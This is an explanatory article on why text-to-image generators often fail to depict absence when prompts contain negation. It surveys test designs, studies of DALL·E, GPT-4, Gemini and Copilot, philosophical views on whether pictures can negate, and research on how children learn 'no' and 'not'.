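# Negation in Text-to-Image Generation: Why Models Struggle to Depict Absence and How This Is Tested

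## What it takes to draw an absence

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Today's generators can draw a crowded street market in the style of a woodcut, but many still go wrong on a prompt as simple as "a boy who has no shoes". The typical wrong picture is well drawn and sensibly lit, but the boy is wearing shoes.

Researchers have been collecting pictures like this for several years. Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) asked OpenAI's DALL·E 2 for a woman without a handbag, and it drew a woman with one. Vatsa, Bharati and colleagues (2025), in *From No to Know*, tried negated prompts about a dog's ears in English and Hindi, and DALL·E 3 and Llama 3.2 kept producing dogs with ears. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, still found lamps in pictures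 of "a desk without a lamp". They show examples from three recent generators in which an object such as a tree looks nearly the same whether the prompt asked for it or excluded it. They worry most about uses that depend on the exclusion, such as a child-free advertisement or a product photograph that must not show a logo.

### From prompt to picture

Most generators consist of several parts, and a negation can get lost in any of them.

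A text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents them with one or more vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Many generators use the text encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give an image and a fitting caption similar vectors. *SpaceVLM* (2025) traces many unwanted objects in generated pictures to CLIP's weak handling of negation. Some generators use one vector for the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open generators, uses one per token, so "no" has its own vector, and the vector for "shoes" can vary with the words before it. Newer systems often replace CLIP with a full language model. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Qwen-Image uses the last-layer output of a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. The generator in *Lens* (2026) uses GPT-OSS, a language model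 that OpenAI released for anyone to run.

The picture itself usually comes from a process called diffusion. The program starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step, and at every step the numbers from the text encoder influence what emerges. Among the generators that Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NEGT2IBENCH*, ran, the number of steps was between 4 and 50. All this normally happens on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt with the same seed and settings should lead to the same picture. (Other generators, which Elfatairy and colleagues group as autoregressive or hybrid, build the picture piece by piece instead.)

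In this basic design, the program never compares the finished picture with the prompt to remove any shoes it drew by mistake. The word "no" can affect the picture only through the numbers that guide it as it forms.

Some products use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it, typically to make it longer and more specific. *Lens* calls this part the Reasoner. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers says that the main language model (GPT-5.5, for example) automatically revises the prompt, and that the developer can look up the revised text afterwards. DALL·E 3 already worked this way, using GPT-4. In *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) examined how GPT-4 rewrote prompts such as "something that is not a potato". Sometimes it dropped the potato and named an apple. More often it kept the potato in the text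 and suggested other things beside it, such as a bowl of strawberries. Otherwise it left the negation more or less unchanged.

Rewriting the prompt changes what a test measures. Suppose the language model turns "a boy who has no shoes" into "a barefoot boy on a beach". The image model then gets a prompt with no negation in it, so a correct picture is evidence about the rewriter. This is fine for someone who just wants the picture, but a problem for anyone testing whether the image model can use the word "no". Since developers can swap the Reasoner in *Lens* without retraining the rest, two products could share one image model and still differ in how well they handle negation.

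### Kinds of negation

Conwell and colleagues mention three uses of "no" and "not" that language researchers commonly distinguish. Rejection is refusing something, as when a child pushes away a spoon and says "no". Nonexistence is absence, as in "no shoes". Denial is saying that a statement is false, as in "that is not a chair". Rejection rarely comes up in image generation, but the other two do, and they can be hard to tell apart. Conwell and colleagues count "something that is not a snail" as nonexistence because a correct picture contains no snail. The phrase could also be read as denial, since it says of some particular thing that it is not a snail.

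Vatsa and colleagues sort the ways of expressing negation across many languages into four groups with sixteen subtypes. Gautam and colleagues build their tests on the three groups that matter most for written English prompts, which are separate words ("no streetlights"), affixes ("unlit") and antonyms ("dirty" for "clean"). Negation can apply to an object, an attribute of an object or a relation between objects.

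| Kind | Example | What must be missing | What must stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistence | "a desk without a lamp" | the lamp | the desk |
| Denial | "that is not a chair" | a chair, in the place meant | some other thing in that place |
| Affix | "an unlit lamp on the table" | the light | the lamp and the table |
| Antonym | "a dirty shirt", for a shirt that is not clean | the cleanness | the shirt |
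| Negated attribute | "a non-red cup" | the red | the cup |
| Negated relation | "the backpack is not above the parking meter" | that arrangement | both objects |

The rows overlap, because some describe the wording and others the target. "A non-red cup" negates an attribute and does it with an affix.

The last column matters because leaving out the lamp is correct for "no lamp" but a mistake for "unlit lamp", even though the picture then contains no lit lamp. Elfatairy and colleagues make the same point with "a non-wooden bench". A picture without any bench contains no wooden bench either, so it would pass under a careless scoring rule. They require every object named in the prompt to appear.

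Antonyms are arguably different from the other forms of negation. "Dirty" means roughly "not clean", but a painter can paint dirt, and presumably many captions contain the word "dirty". Affixes seem harder, and they cause trouble even in text alone. Gautam and colleagues tested seven language models as writers of test prompts, and all seven did worst on affixes. A typical mistake was to change "unlit" back to "lit".

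Negation can also combine with other grammar, such as conditionals. One example in Vatsa and colleagues' taxonomy is a request for a Christmas scene in which, if there is a tree, it has no ornaments. A scene with no tree would satisfy the request.

### Why a picture has no sign for "not"

A sentence can deny something by including a word such as "not", but pictures seem to have no equivalent. In *Pictures Have Propositional Content*, the philosopher Alex Grzankowski quotes Mark Sainsbury, who wrote, "There is no such thing as the negation of a picture". Tim Crane similarly holds that nobody can deny what a picture shows using the picture alone. One has to add something that isn't pictorial, for example by holding up a painting of a coronation and saying "this is not how it was".

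Grzankowski, following Flint Schier, holds that a picture can represent a thing as not green only indirectly, by showing it in another colour, such as red. A red thing is also not blue, not yellow, and not any number of other things, and it would be odd to say that the picture depicts all of these facts. Likewise, leaving unicorns out of a landscape doesn't amount to depicting that there are no unicorns.

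Conventions can get around this. People could agree that a "~" in the corner of a picture means things were not as shown, and the red bar across a cigarette on a no-smoking sign works much the same way. Leonore Oversteegen and Joost Schilperoord go further in *Can pictures say no or not*, concluding from an analysis and a pilot study of advertisements that pictures can express negation or denial. An image generator could borrow such devices, and a boy with a red cross over his shoes would be a kind of answer to the prompt, though almost certainly not the one the user wanted.

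The dispute about what pictures can express is less of an obstacle to testing generators than it seems, because a tester checks whether a sentence is true of the scene a picture shows. Grzankowski grants that a picture cannot express a negated proposition but argues that it can still be accurate or inaccurate. Similarly, the sentence "the boy has no shoes" is true of the scene in a picture of a barefoot boy, even though the picture cannot express the negation.

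Drawing an absence requires drawing something else in its place, called here the alternative. For a boy without shoes, the alternative is usually bare feet, though socks would also work. If long grass hides the boy's feet, or the portrait stops at his waist, a rule that only checks for shoes would accept the picture, but a person who asked for a boy without shoes would probably be dissatisfied. Showing that something is absent is therefore different from not showing it, and anyone designing a test has to decide which of the two to count.

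The number of alternatives a negation leaves varies widely between prompts. "Something that is not a snail" allows everything except snails. Elfatairy and colleagues use a list of ten colours in their tests, so "a non-red cup" leaves nine. They define near and far as exact complements, so "The backpack is not far from the parking meter" leaves only one possibility. In the same tests, "not in front of" leaves two, since the object may be behind or at about the same depth.

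In *Logical Relations between Pictures*, the philosopher Jan Westerhoff (2005) defines the negation of a picture relative to a fixed collection. If a gallery holds only pictures of a peach, a quince and a raspberry, then the negation of the peach picture is the quince and raspberry pictures taken together. The definition doesn't determine which of the remaining pictures to produce, however, and an image generator has to make that choice.

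Conwell and colleagues suggest that someone who has to imagine "something that is not a sheep" probably first substitutes a positive idea, perhaps a shoe-box, and then imagines that. They loosely compare this to a language model rewriting the prompt before the image model gets it. Experiments that compare people with generators have varied how easily an alternative comes to mind.

### Negated prompts and negative prompts

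Negated prompts are often confused with negative prompts. A negated prompt is an ordinary instruction that contains a negation, such as "a desk without a lamp". A negative prompt is a list of things to avoid in the picture, which the user enters in a separate field that some generators offer. For the same desk, the user would type "a desk" in the main field and "lamp" in the negative prompt field, with no "not" or "without" in either.

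With a negative prompt, the user has already decided what the negation applies to and moved it out of the sentence. The software then uses a formula that doesn't depend on grammar to push the image away from what "lamp" normally produces. Elfatairy and colleagues therefore treat success with negative prompts as evidence about steering, not as evidence that a generator can follow a negation written in the prompt. Gautam and colleagues also make this distinction.

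In its basic form, the negative prompt field applies to the whole picture, so typing "shoes" there would be a poor way to remove the shoes from one child and leave them on another.

### Paired prompts and contrastive prompts

A single negated prompt is weak evidence of how a model handles negation, since the image may look as it does for many other reasons. Testers have two main ways of getting stronger evidence from a prompt.

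One way to test negation is to use pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in whether a feature is asserted or negated, such as "a boy who has shoes" and "a boy who has no shoes". Gautam and colleagues produce both pictures from the same seed wherever the generator allows it, so that any difference should come from the wording. If the shoes appear for the positive prompt and not for the negated one, the negation worked. If they appear in both pictures, the negation had too little effect, a failure called under-suppression. If they appear in neither, the generator couldn't draw the feature, so the pair gives no evidence about negation. In an inversion, the shoes appear only when the prompt negates them, which would show that "no" has a systematic effect in the wrong direction.

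The other way is to use a contrastive prompt, which gives a feature to one thing and denies it to another in the same sentence, as in "the girl has shoes and the boy has no shoes". If both children appear with their feet visible, there are four possible combinations of who has shoes.

| Girl | Boy | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| shoes | shoes | Under-suppression: the boy is drawn as if "no" were absent |
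| shoes | no shoes | Correct |
| no shoes | shoes | Reversal: the feature and its absence are on the wrong children |
| no shoes | no shoes | Over-extension: the absence has spread to the girl |

A generator that used a separate coin toss to decide whether each child wore shoes would produce the right picture a quarter of the time, while one that always gave shoes to both children or neither would never produce it.

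Another advantage of contrastive prompts is that the children can be swapped. "The boy has shoes and the girl has no shoes" contains exactly the same words as the original prompt, so a generator that responds only to which words occur, not their order, cannot distinguish the two. It may produce a correct picture for one prompt by luck, but that picture would be wrong for the other.

However, a contrastive prompt tests two abilities at once. The generator has to interpret the negation and attach each feature to the right child. The second task is hard even without negation. Leivada and colleagues gave DALL·E 2 the prompt "the man is drinking water and the woman is drinking orange juice", and in every picture both people were drinking orange juice. So when a generator draws shoes on both children, the "no" may have had no effect, or the generator may have wrongly applied the girl's shoes to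 the boy as well, and the picture looks the same either way. Reversal has the same problem, because a generator could mix up the children without misreading "no".

Leivada and colleagues also tested the contrastive prompt "The man eats pizza but the woman does not" and got one accurate picture. This wording adds another difficulty because the reader has to supply the missing "eat pizza". A fair test would compare it with a similarly structured affirmative prompt, such as "the girl has shoes and the boy has sandals", and count how many of the errors remain without the negation.

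### Accidental success

An image can satisfy a negated prompt even when the negation had no effect on it. Elfatairy and colleagues give the example of "a cup that is not flying". Cups rarely fly in pictures, so a generator may well produce a cup on a table even if "not" had no influence. If a test contains enough prompts like this, a generator that only draws typical scenes will appear to handle negation.

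A generator can fail to apply a negation in two ways, which push its score in opposite directions. Suppose it draws a red cup 5% of the time when the prompt is "a cup". If it loses the whole phrase "non-red" from the prompt "a non-red cup", 95% of its pictures will still pass. If it loses only the "non", it is in effect working from "a red cup", and nearly every picture will fail. A middling score could come from a mixture of the two, even if the generator never handles negation.

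Testers can make it less likely that a model passes by luck, though they can't rule it out. Elfatairy and colleagues had a language model select attributes and relations that could reasonably appear, which excludes prompts like "a cup that is not flying". Paired prompts also help, because if "a cup that is flying" produces a cup on a table, the same image for the negated prompt shouldn't count as a success. The most direct check would be a third prompt that doesn't mention the feature, such as "a cup", to measure how often the feature appears anyway. Elfatairy and colleagues propose this control for their own benchmark but have not run it, and they acknowledge that their scores measure whether the forbidden feature is absent, not whether the model understood the negation.

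By this standard, "a boy who has no shoes" is a fairly good test item, since most boys in pictures presumably wear shoes. It would be much worse if the boy were on a beach, because a generator might well draw bare feet there with or without the "no".

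## Hand-written prompts judged by people

The first tests of negation in image generators had few of these safeguards. Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups each wrote a handful of prompts, ran every prompt a few times, and judged the pictures by eye or paid other people to do so.

They tested generators that are now old, namely OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 and the image features that GPT-4, Gemini and Copilot had in 2024. OpenAI announced on its *Deprecations* page that it would remove both DALL·E models from its developer interface on May 12, 2026, and Notebookcheck reports that it did so that day. OpenAI recommended gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1-mini as replacements, but by November 2026 it was already retiring the later gpt-image-2 in favour of gpt-image-2.6. A current generator may therefore do much better on the same prompts or fail in other ways.

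### DALL·E 2 in 2022

In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave the system fourteen captions they expected to be difficult and got ten pictures for each. One caption, which tested negation, described a couple in evening dress who are walking home and get caught in heavy rain "with no umbrellas".

In the first batch, eight of the ten couples had no umbrella. Marcus and colleagues counted six of these pictures as clearly correct, because one couple seemed to be indoors and another stood in a wet street where the rain may have stopped. The pictures looked like photographs, and OpenAI did not let users publish photorealistic pictures of people who might be recognizable, so Marcus and colleagues asked for an oil painting of the same scene. Five of the ten couples in that batch had no umbrella. For a third batch, they used a caption that they forgot to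 record but think was nearly identical. Two of those ten pictures were correct, and the other eight had umbrellas.

Half of the thirty pictures left out the umbrella, but the share varied from eight in ten in one batch to two in ten in another. Style may explain part of this spread. Marcus and colleagues noticed that the ten pictures for any one caption shared a style even when the caption didn't ask for one, so they aren't fully independent trials. Oil paintings of elegant couples in the rain also tend to include umbrellas, which may have made the second request harder than the first. Nobody ran the caption without its last three words, so it is hard to tell how much the "no" contributed to the successes.

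Marcus and colleagues argue that whether getting half the pictures right is a good result depends on what the program is for. A graphic artist who picks the best of ten pictures needs only one good one, while a safety-critical application needs a much higher standard. The same system can meet the first standard and fail the second. If each picture independently had a 50% chance of being right, a batch of ten would contain at least one right picture 99.9% of the time, but all ten would be right only 0.1% of the time. Of the fourteen captions, five produced at least one fully satisfactory picture and none produced ten.

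Another of their captions required an absence without using negation. It put a man in the shadow of a maple tree in New England in January, and DALL·E 2 drew the maple without leaves, which Marcus and colleagues had thought might be hard for it. So DALL·E 2 could leave out part of an object when the rest of the scene made it normal for that part to be missing. With the umbrellas, the rest of the scene suggested the opposite of what the caption asked for.

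Later that year Leivada and colleagues tested DALL·E 2 more systematically, on eight grammatical phenomena with five items each. They ran the prompts in August and October 2022, kept the first pictures it returned, without selection, and scored each item by the share of pictures that matched the prompt. The handbag prompt is one of the five negation items. Two other items are contrastive prompts with a negation, but the study classed them under ellipsis (the omission of words that the reader can supply).

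| Prompt | Pictures that matched | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "A tall woman without a handbag" | 0 of 4 | Every picture has a handbag |
| A man with a red and a blue sweater who is not wearing "the former" | 0 of 4 | No picture has two sweaters |
| A rainy street without cars | 2 of 4 | Two pictures have cars |
| "A boy with a green t-shirt without red buttons" | 3 of 4 | One picture is wrong |
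| "A tall tree, not green or black" | 0 of 4 | Every tree is green |
| "The man eats pizza but the woman does not" | 1 of 4 | Only one picture has the right person eating |
| "The woman wears a blue shirt, but the man does not" | 0 of 4 | The man wears a blue shirt in every picture |

The five negation prompts produced 5 correct pictures out of 20, but they are not equally informative. The prompt for a boy without red buttons scored best, but this looks like accidental success because T-shirts rarely have buttons of any colour. The sweater prompt failed because DALL·E 2 never drew a second sweater, so it would have failed however the model handled "not". The handbag prompt is better evidence because all four women had a handbag. If DALL·E 2 had ignored the phrase "without a handbag", it would presumably have drawn at least some women without one, so the word "handbag" probably made it draw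 the bags.

The affirmative items make the contrastive scores hard to interpret. Leivada and colleagues also ran five prompts that join two positive statements with "and", including the water and orange juice prompt. Four of the five scored zero. For "The boy wears a red hat and the girl wears a blue tie", for example, DALL·E 2 never gave the girl a blue tie. The fifth, a woman with a red apple and a man with a green one, was right in all four pictures, so the average was 20%, slightly lower than the 25% for the negation items. DALL·E 2 was so bad at giving different things to different people that we can infer little about how it handles "does not" from the man's blue shirt.

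Leivada and colleagues themselves had doubts about scoring. They asked what level of agreement among judges should count as a success ("40%? 70%?") and whether such figures partly reflect judges' preferences or their generosity towards ambiguous pictures. They suggested asking people to describe the images freely or to choose between several descriptions. Their stated aim was to find out what kinds of error DALL·E 2 makes, not how often it makes them, and the table should be read that way. This aim is harder to reconcile with their conclusion that the failures reflect a qualitative difference between human language processing and current AI, and four pictures per prompt is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

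### DALL·E 3 and the rewritten prompt

One way to address generous judging was to use outside raters. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) collected judgments from 169 people on DALL·E 2's pictures of fifteen simple relations, and found that about 22% of the pictures matched their prompts. Two years later, Conwell and colleagues used similar methods to test DALL·E 3 and added negation.

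They chose six ordinary objects: a knife, a potato, a spoon, a frog, a snail and a sheep. For each, they asked for a photorealistic image of "something that is not a [object]". They ran every prompt in two conditions and kept the first 18 pictures each time, for a total of 216.

The two conditions differ in how GPT-4 was told to handle the prompt before passing it to DALL·E 3. According to OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?*, developers could not switch off GPT-4's rewriting, but they could give it instructions. In the "modified" condition, Conwell and colleagues let GPT-4 rewrite the prompt freely. In the "unmodified" condition, they put a sentence that OpenAI recommended for testing in front of the prompt, telling GPT-4 to add no detail and use the text as it was. The prompts still passed through GPT-4, but the instruction worked for nearly all of their prompts about relations.

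The raters were 30 people in the United States, recruited online. One failed the attention checks, and the other 29 each viewed twelve grids of 18 pictures, one grid for each combination of object and condition. The original prompt appeared above each grid, and raters clicked on every picture that matched it. The instructions said that all, some or none of the pictures might match. Raters never saw GPT-4's rewritten text.

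On average, 12.3% of raters accepted a picture from the unmodified condition (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 17.1) and 40.7% accepted one from the modified condition (32.9 to 48.4). These acceptance rates are slightly different from the share of pictures that were correct. Conwell and colleagues write that the unmodified prompts "invariably" led to pictures of the forbidden object. If so, none of those pictures were correct, and the 12.3% consists of raters' mistakes and looser readings of the prompt, such as accepting a picture of a snail on a leaf because the leaf is not a snail.

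For comparison, raters accepted 45% of DALL·E 3's pictures of simple physical relations such as "a potato under a spoon", and 16.9% of DALL·E 2's on similar prompts. For prompts that specified a number of objects, agreement fell from about 75% for one object to about 9% for six.

To understand why rewriting helped and why it did not help more, Conwell and colleagues sorted GPT-4's rewrites into three kinds by their own judgment. They left out the frog rewrites, which had been lost to an error in the interface's output.

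| Kind of rewrite | Share | What GPT-4 did | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | about 13% | Removed the potato and named something else, such as an apple | Almost always right |
| Addition | about 71% | Kept the potato in the text and suggested other objects | Wrong more often than right |
| No change | about 16% | Left the negation more or less as it was | Almost always wrong |

Replacement should work because it leaves no negation for the image model to handle. Conwell and colleagues consider it an obvious way to make negation work in images, but GPT-4 seldom used it.

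If raters accepted every replacement picture, and accepted the no-change pictures at the 12.3% rate of the unmodified condition, those two kinds would account for about 15 of the 40.7 percentage points. That would leave about 26 points for addition, which made up 71% of the rewrites, so raters would have accepted roughly 36% of its pictures. This estimate is approximate, partly because the frog counts towards the 40.7% but not towards the shares. Adding alternatives therefore seems to work better than leaving the prompt alone, but about two thirds of the time it wasn't enough.

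GPT-4 often wrote something like "not a potato, for example an apple, or a pear, or a book", and DALL·E 3 would draw all four objects together. Conwell and colleagues see this as a failure on "or" as well as on "not". The failure on "or" is arguably the lesser mistake. In logic, "or" allows more than one option to hold, so a picture with an apple, a pear and a book would satisfy the request, even though most people who said this would expect only one of them. The picture is wrong because it includes the potato. Both errors would follow if DALL·E 3 treated the text mainly as a list of things to include, since each suggestion from GPT-4 would then add an object without removing the potato.

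DALL·E 3 included the unwanted object in the picture, which Conwell and colleagues loosely compare to the "white bear" effect, the difficulty people have in not thinking of a white bear after being told not to. The parallel is limited because a person who can't stop thinking of the bear can still leave it out of a drawing.

The strong version of the psychological theory holds that trying to suppress a thought can make it more accessible than it would otherwise be. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) looked for this in language models by measuring how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal states. Concepts that the prompt told the model to suppress were much easier to recover than concepts the prompt never mentioned, but generally harder to recover than concepts it mentioned plainly. A few individual components of the models occasionally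 showed the reverse. Overall, the instruction weakened the concept without removing it. The experiments did not involve image generators, but if the same held for them, the result would be under-suppression rather than inversion.

### The "NO syndrome"

In *Negation Blindness in Large Language Models*, Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2024) tested whole chatbots instead of an image model on its own. They gave GPT-4, Gemini and Copilot five prompts containing "no", in English, Hindi and French, and ran each prompt five times. Gemini would not draw people, so the first prompt sometimes asked for a dog instead of a person. It also refused to make pictures from Hindi or French prompts, so its results are in English only. Nadeem and colleagues marked each of the 175 resulting pictures as correct or incorrect.

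They counted 72% of GPT-4's pictures as wrong, 83% of Copilot's and 60% of Gemini's, and call the pattern the "NO syndrome". The differences between the products were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few prompts. They also report entropy, a measure of unpredictability, but when a picture can only be right or wrong, entropy can be calculated from the error rate and adds no information.

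The prompts differed more than the products did. Adding up their counts over all products and languages gives the following.

| Prompt | Wrong pictures out of 35 |
|---|---|
| An elephant with no tusks | 34 |
| Flowers with no blue color | 31 |
| A person or dog with no spectacles | 28 |
| A market with no car | 19 |
| A car with no dog on top | 19 |

Elephants in pictures usually have tusks, so a generator that ignored the words "with no tusks" would also have failed. But hardly any picture of a car has a dog on its roof, so a generator that ignored "with no dog on top" would have passed nearly every time. More than half of the pictures were wrong, so naming the dog seems to have brought it into the picture. Blue flowers are probably a milder case of the same effect. The elephant prompt combines both problems, since tusks are typical and the prompt also names them.

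Some prompts with "no" worked. When Nadeem and colleagues asked for the inside of a mosque with no worshippers and a room with no furniture, the three products got these right almost every time. The researchers could not predict which prompts would work. One plausible explanation is that empty prayer halls and empty rooms are common subjects for photographs, and that a rewriter can easily use "empty" instead. The bare maple tree also fits this explanation, since a tree without leaves is an ordinary picture.

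Nadeem and colleagues also noticed that the chatbots' text often didn't match their pictures. GPT-4 produced an elephant with tusks but described it as an elephant without tusks in its natural habitat. They infer that the text is based on the request rather than the finished picture, so nothing in the system corrects the mistake. The chatbots followed negative instructions when asked only for text, and each time they were told to describe the Earth without using the word "Earth", they did so.

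This makes the paper's title a little misleading. It attributes the blindness to large language models, but they did well on the only task that involved language alone. The fault could lie in the image generator or in how the chatbot passed on the request. For GPT-4, the second may well be the cause, because ChatGPT generated its images with DALL·E 3 at the time, and Conwell and colleagues found that GPT-4 often left the unwanted object in the prompt.

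### What a handful of prompts can establish

These small sets can refute a claim of reliability. GPT-4 drew tusks in all fifteen of its attempts at a tuskless elephant, which is enough to show that it could not be trusted with that request. Marcus and Davis wrote of Conwell and colleagues' results that any one trial might be correct, "but there is never much of a guarantee".

Hand-written tests are a poor way to measure how often a generator fails. If a prompt fails four times out of four, the true success rate could still be as high as about 50%, because a generator that succeeds half the time will fail four times in a row one time in sixteen. Making more pictures per prompt fixes this, but the larger problem is that scores vary so much from prompt to prompt. Conwell and colleagues' 216 pictures all came from one sentence template filled with six different nouns. "Something that is not a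 potato" is also a strange request, with no scene and no obvious alternative, and a generator that fails it could still manage "a desk without a lamp".

The choice of prompts also lowers the scores. Marcus and colleagues state that they deliberately looked for weaknesses. Nadeem and colleagues tried various prompts and kept "the most promising, common, and straightforward" ones. If "promising" meant likely to fail, their error rates overstate how often models fail on negated prompts in general.

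None of these studies included the controls needed to isolate the effect of "no". Leivada and colleagues came closest to a paired prompt by asking for a rainy street both with and without cars, but no study tested a rainy street prompt that didn't mention cars.

Careful human judges can catch problems that an automated check would miss, at least in a set as small as thirty pictures. Marcus and colleagues, for example, noticed that one of their couples without umbrellas was standing indoors, which a program that only checks for umbrellas would not have detected.

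People can also rerun hand-written prompts on newer systems. In July 2025, Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, gave GPT-4o seventeen prompts that had first been tried on DALL·E 2 in the autumn of 2022. The prompts were about strange combinations of objects and body parts, not negation. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, granted that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL·E 2 in informal tests, although some failures remained.

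These early studies used different rules for success, so their results cannot be directly compared to track progress over time. Davis gave GPT-4o three chances at each prompt, while Leivada and colleagues counted the share of correct pictures in the first set. A generator with an independent 40% chance of success on each try would average 40% when scored by the share of correct pictures, but would pass 78% of the time when given three chances.

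## How children come to understand negation

Negation is harder than affirmation for people too, and hardest for young children, even though "no" is one of the first words they say. *How to Learn Nothing* (Gomes, 2024) cites parents' reports that half of English-speaking children say "no" by 15 months. Children start to say "not" about a year later. But a two-year-old who hears "look at the boy who has no apples" will usually look at the boy who has them.

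### What children use "no" for

Developmental psychologists distinguish the same three uses of negation that Conwell and colleagues mention: rejection, nonexistence and denial. Lois Bloom studied conversations between three children aged 19 to 24 months and their caregivers, and reported in 1970 that the children mostly rejected things ("No veggies!") or remarked that something was gone ("No more!"). Denials such as "That's not a cat!" came later, at about two and a half. *Grasping the Alternative* (Doyle, Friesen and colleagues, 2019) gives similar ages in its summary of the literature: about 12 months for rejection and nonexistence, and 24 to 30 months for denial.

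Denial probably comes later because it is more demanding. A child can refuse a spoon just by reacting to it, but to deny that an animal is a cat, the child has to compare what someone said with what is there. Bloom suggested that this requires holding two propositions in mind at once.

Part of the order may be only apparent, though. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman, in *The development of negation in language and thought*, point out that toddlers may have more occasions to refuse things than to dispute facts. Adults can also more easily interpret a one-word "no" when the child obviously doesn't want what is being offered.

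The order also seems to vary between languages. Çabuk-Ballı, Küntay and colleagues (2025), in *The road to negation*, cite earlier work in which rejection came first in English and Tamil, but nonexistence came first in Hong Kong Cantonese. They then analysed recordings of ten children aged two to three, two for each of five very different languages: Chintang (spoken in Nepal), English, Indonesian, Sesotho and Turkish. They found no clear timeline. Children used denial from the age of two in all five languages, but in different proportions. At two, the Chintang-speaking children used negation almost entirely for rejection, and their use of denial then grew, while the English-speaking children's use of denial was more stable. Children tended to produce the uses they heard in speech addressed to them, and English-speaking adults used denial with their children more often than the other adults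 did.

These results are evidence against the view that children don't begin making denials until two and a half. They are much weaker evidence about whether rejection comes before denial, because the recordings start at age two, when children have typically been refusing things for a year. With two children per language, some of the differences between languages could be differences between families.

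### A missing concept or an unlearned word

Children may be slow to learn denial because one-year-olds lack the concept of negation. Pea suggested in 1980 that their "no" expresses narrower concepts, such as rejection, and that they acquire the general one later. Alternatively, one-year-olds may already be able to think that something is not so, but still have to learn that "no" and "not" are the words for it, a task researchers call mapping.

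Some languages have separate words for the narrower concepts. In Tagalog, *ayaw* expresses rejection, *wala* nonexistence and *hindi* negation in general. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman cite a review in which 42 of 95 languages express nonexistence and general negation with entirely different forms. This makes it more believable that an English-speaking toddler's "no" could mean only one of these things.

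Comprehension tests support the idea that the early meanings are limited. In *What Do You Mean, No?*, Feiman, Mody and colleagues (2017) hid a ball in a bucket or a truck and gave children a clue, such as "It's not in the bucket". Children of 20 months could use a positive clue to find the ball, but children did not reliably use the negated one until 27 months. Austin and colleagues (2014) used nearly the same method and found that children succeeded at 24 months. By 27 months, nearly all the children in the 2017 study had been saying "no" for some time, according to their parents. In both studies, children started to understand "no" and "not" at the same age, although they usually say "no" much earlier than "not". The cause of the delay must therefore affect both words, and it could be either the concept of negation or the mapping of the words onto it.

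Gomes notes that children looked in the other container about a year earlier when they could see that the bucket was empty than when they were told. So their difficulty in this task was with the words, not with working out where else to search. However, this doesn't prove that they had the concept of negation, since a child might find the ball just by keeping track of the possible hiding places.

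Even when toddlers succeed with the spoken clue, they may do so for a simpler reason. *A Continuity in Logical Development* raises the possibility that they understand "not in the bucket" as an instruction to avoid the bucket. In *Epistemology for Beginners*, 11 of 13 two-year-olds correctly chose the other box after hearing a negated statement about the first, but a reviewer raised the same concern.

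Gomes and collaborators tested the mapping explanation on adults, who already have the concept of negation. The adults watched videos of parents talking to their children with the sound removed, and guessed which word a parent had said when they heard a beep. They were right more than half the time when the parent had used "no" to forbid something, but only 10% of the time when the parent had used it to deny something. Nobody guessed "not". With subtitles for the rest of the speech, more than half of the guesses were right for denials with either word. The lack of information produced the same pattern in adults that children show. Forbidding and refusing are easy to pick up from the scene, while denial makes sense only to someone who understands the rest of the sentence.

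McDermott-Hinman and Feiman also describe eight children adopted from abroad into English-speaking families between the ages of two and a half and five and a half. Most of them presumably already understood negation in their first language. If toddlers don't use denials until they acquire the concept, these children should have used denials at an earlier stage of learning English than toddlers do. Instead, they shifted from rejection to denial at about the same rate as first-language learners whose sentences were equally long on average. The adopted children showed no sign of a large head start, though a sample of eight could miss a modest one.

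Both findings show that limited knowledge of the language is enough to explain the delay. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman acknowledge that this doesn't show children have the concept of negation from the beginning. They sketch how a child could build it from contrariety, the relation between two statements that cannot both be true but can both be false. "You are in New Jersey" and "you are in outer space" are contraries, because you can't be in both places but could be in California. A child who first learns particular pairs like this could generalize, so that "not in New Jersey" covers everything that rules out being in New Jersey. Westerhoff defines negation for pictures in a similar way.

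Gomes is not convinced and argues that the concept is innate. The definition is still complicated, and it doesn't explain what would prompt a toddler to apply it in a particular situation. Comparing languages could help settle the matter. If children build negation out of rejection, English-speaking children should benefit from using "no" for both. If Tagalog-speaking children mastered *hindi* before English-speaking children mastered the general meaning of "no", that would be evidence against that account.

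### "The boy who has no apples"

A child who understands "not in the bucket" can still fail with other negated sentences. In *The role of context in young children's comprehension of negation*, Nordmeyer and Frank used an eye tracker to see where children aged two to four looked as they listened to sentences. The children first saw three boys, two with apples and one with nothing. Then two new boys appeared, one with apples and one empty-handed, and a voice said "Look at the boy who has no apples" or "Look at the boy who has apples". A second experiment with different children used the same sentences, but the boys without apples held something else, such as presents. The analysis covered 79 children in the first experiment, 77 in the second and 16 adults in each.

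Most children of every age looked at the correct boy after the positive sentence. The negated sentence produced the following results.

| Age | The boy without apples holds nothing | The boy without apples holds presents |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Looked at the boy with apples | No sign of understanding |
| Three | At chance | Looked towards the apples first, and at the correct boy after about 1.6 seconds |
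| Four | About 70% looked at the correct boy | Looked towards the apples first, and at the correct boy after about 1.2 seconds |
| Adults | As accurate as with positive sentences | A slight pull towards the apples |

In the first experiment, two-year-olds treated the negated sentence as if it were positive. They even looked away from the empty-handed boy if they were already looking at him when they heard "apples". This is surprising because the sentence uses "no" for nonexistence, one of the first uses that children produce.

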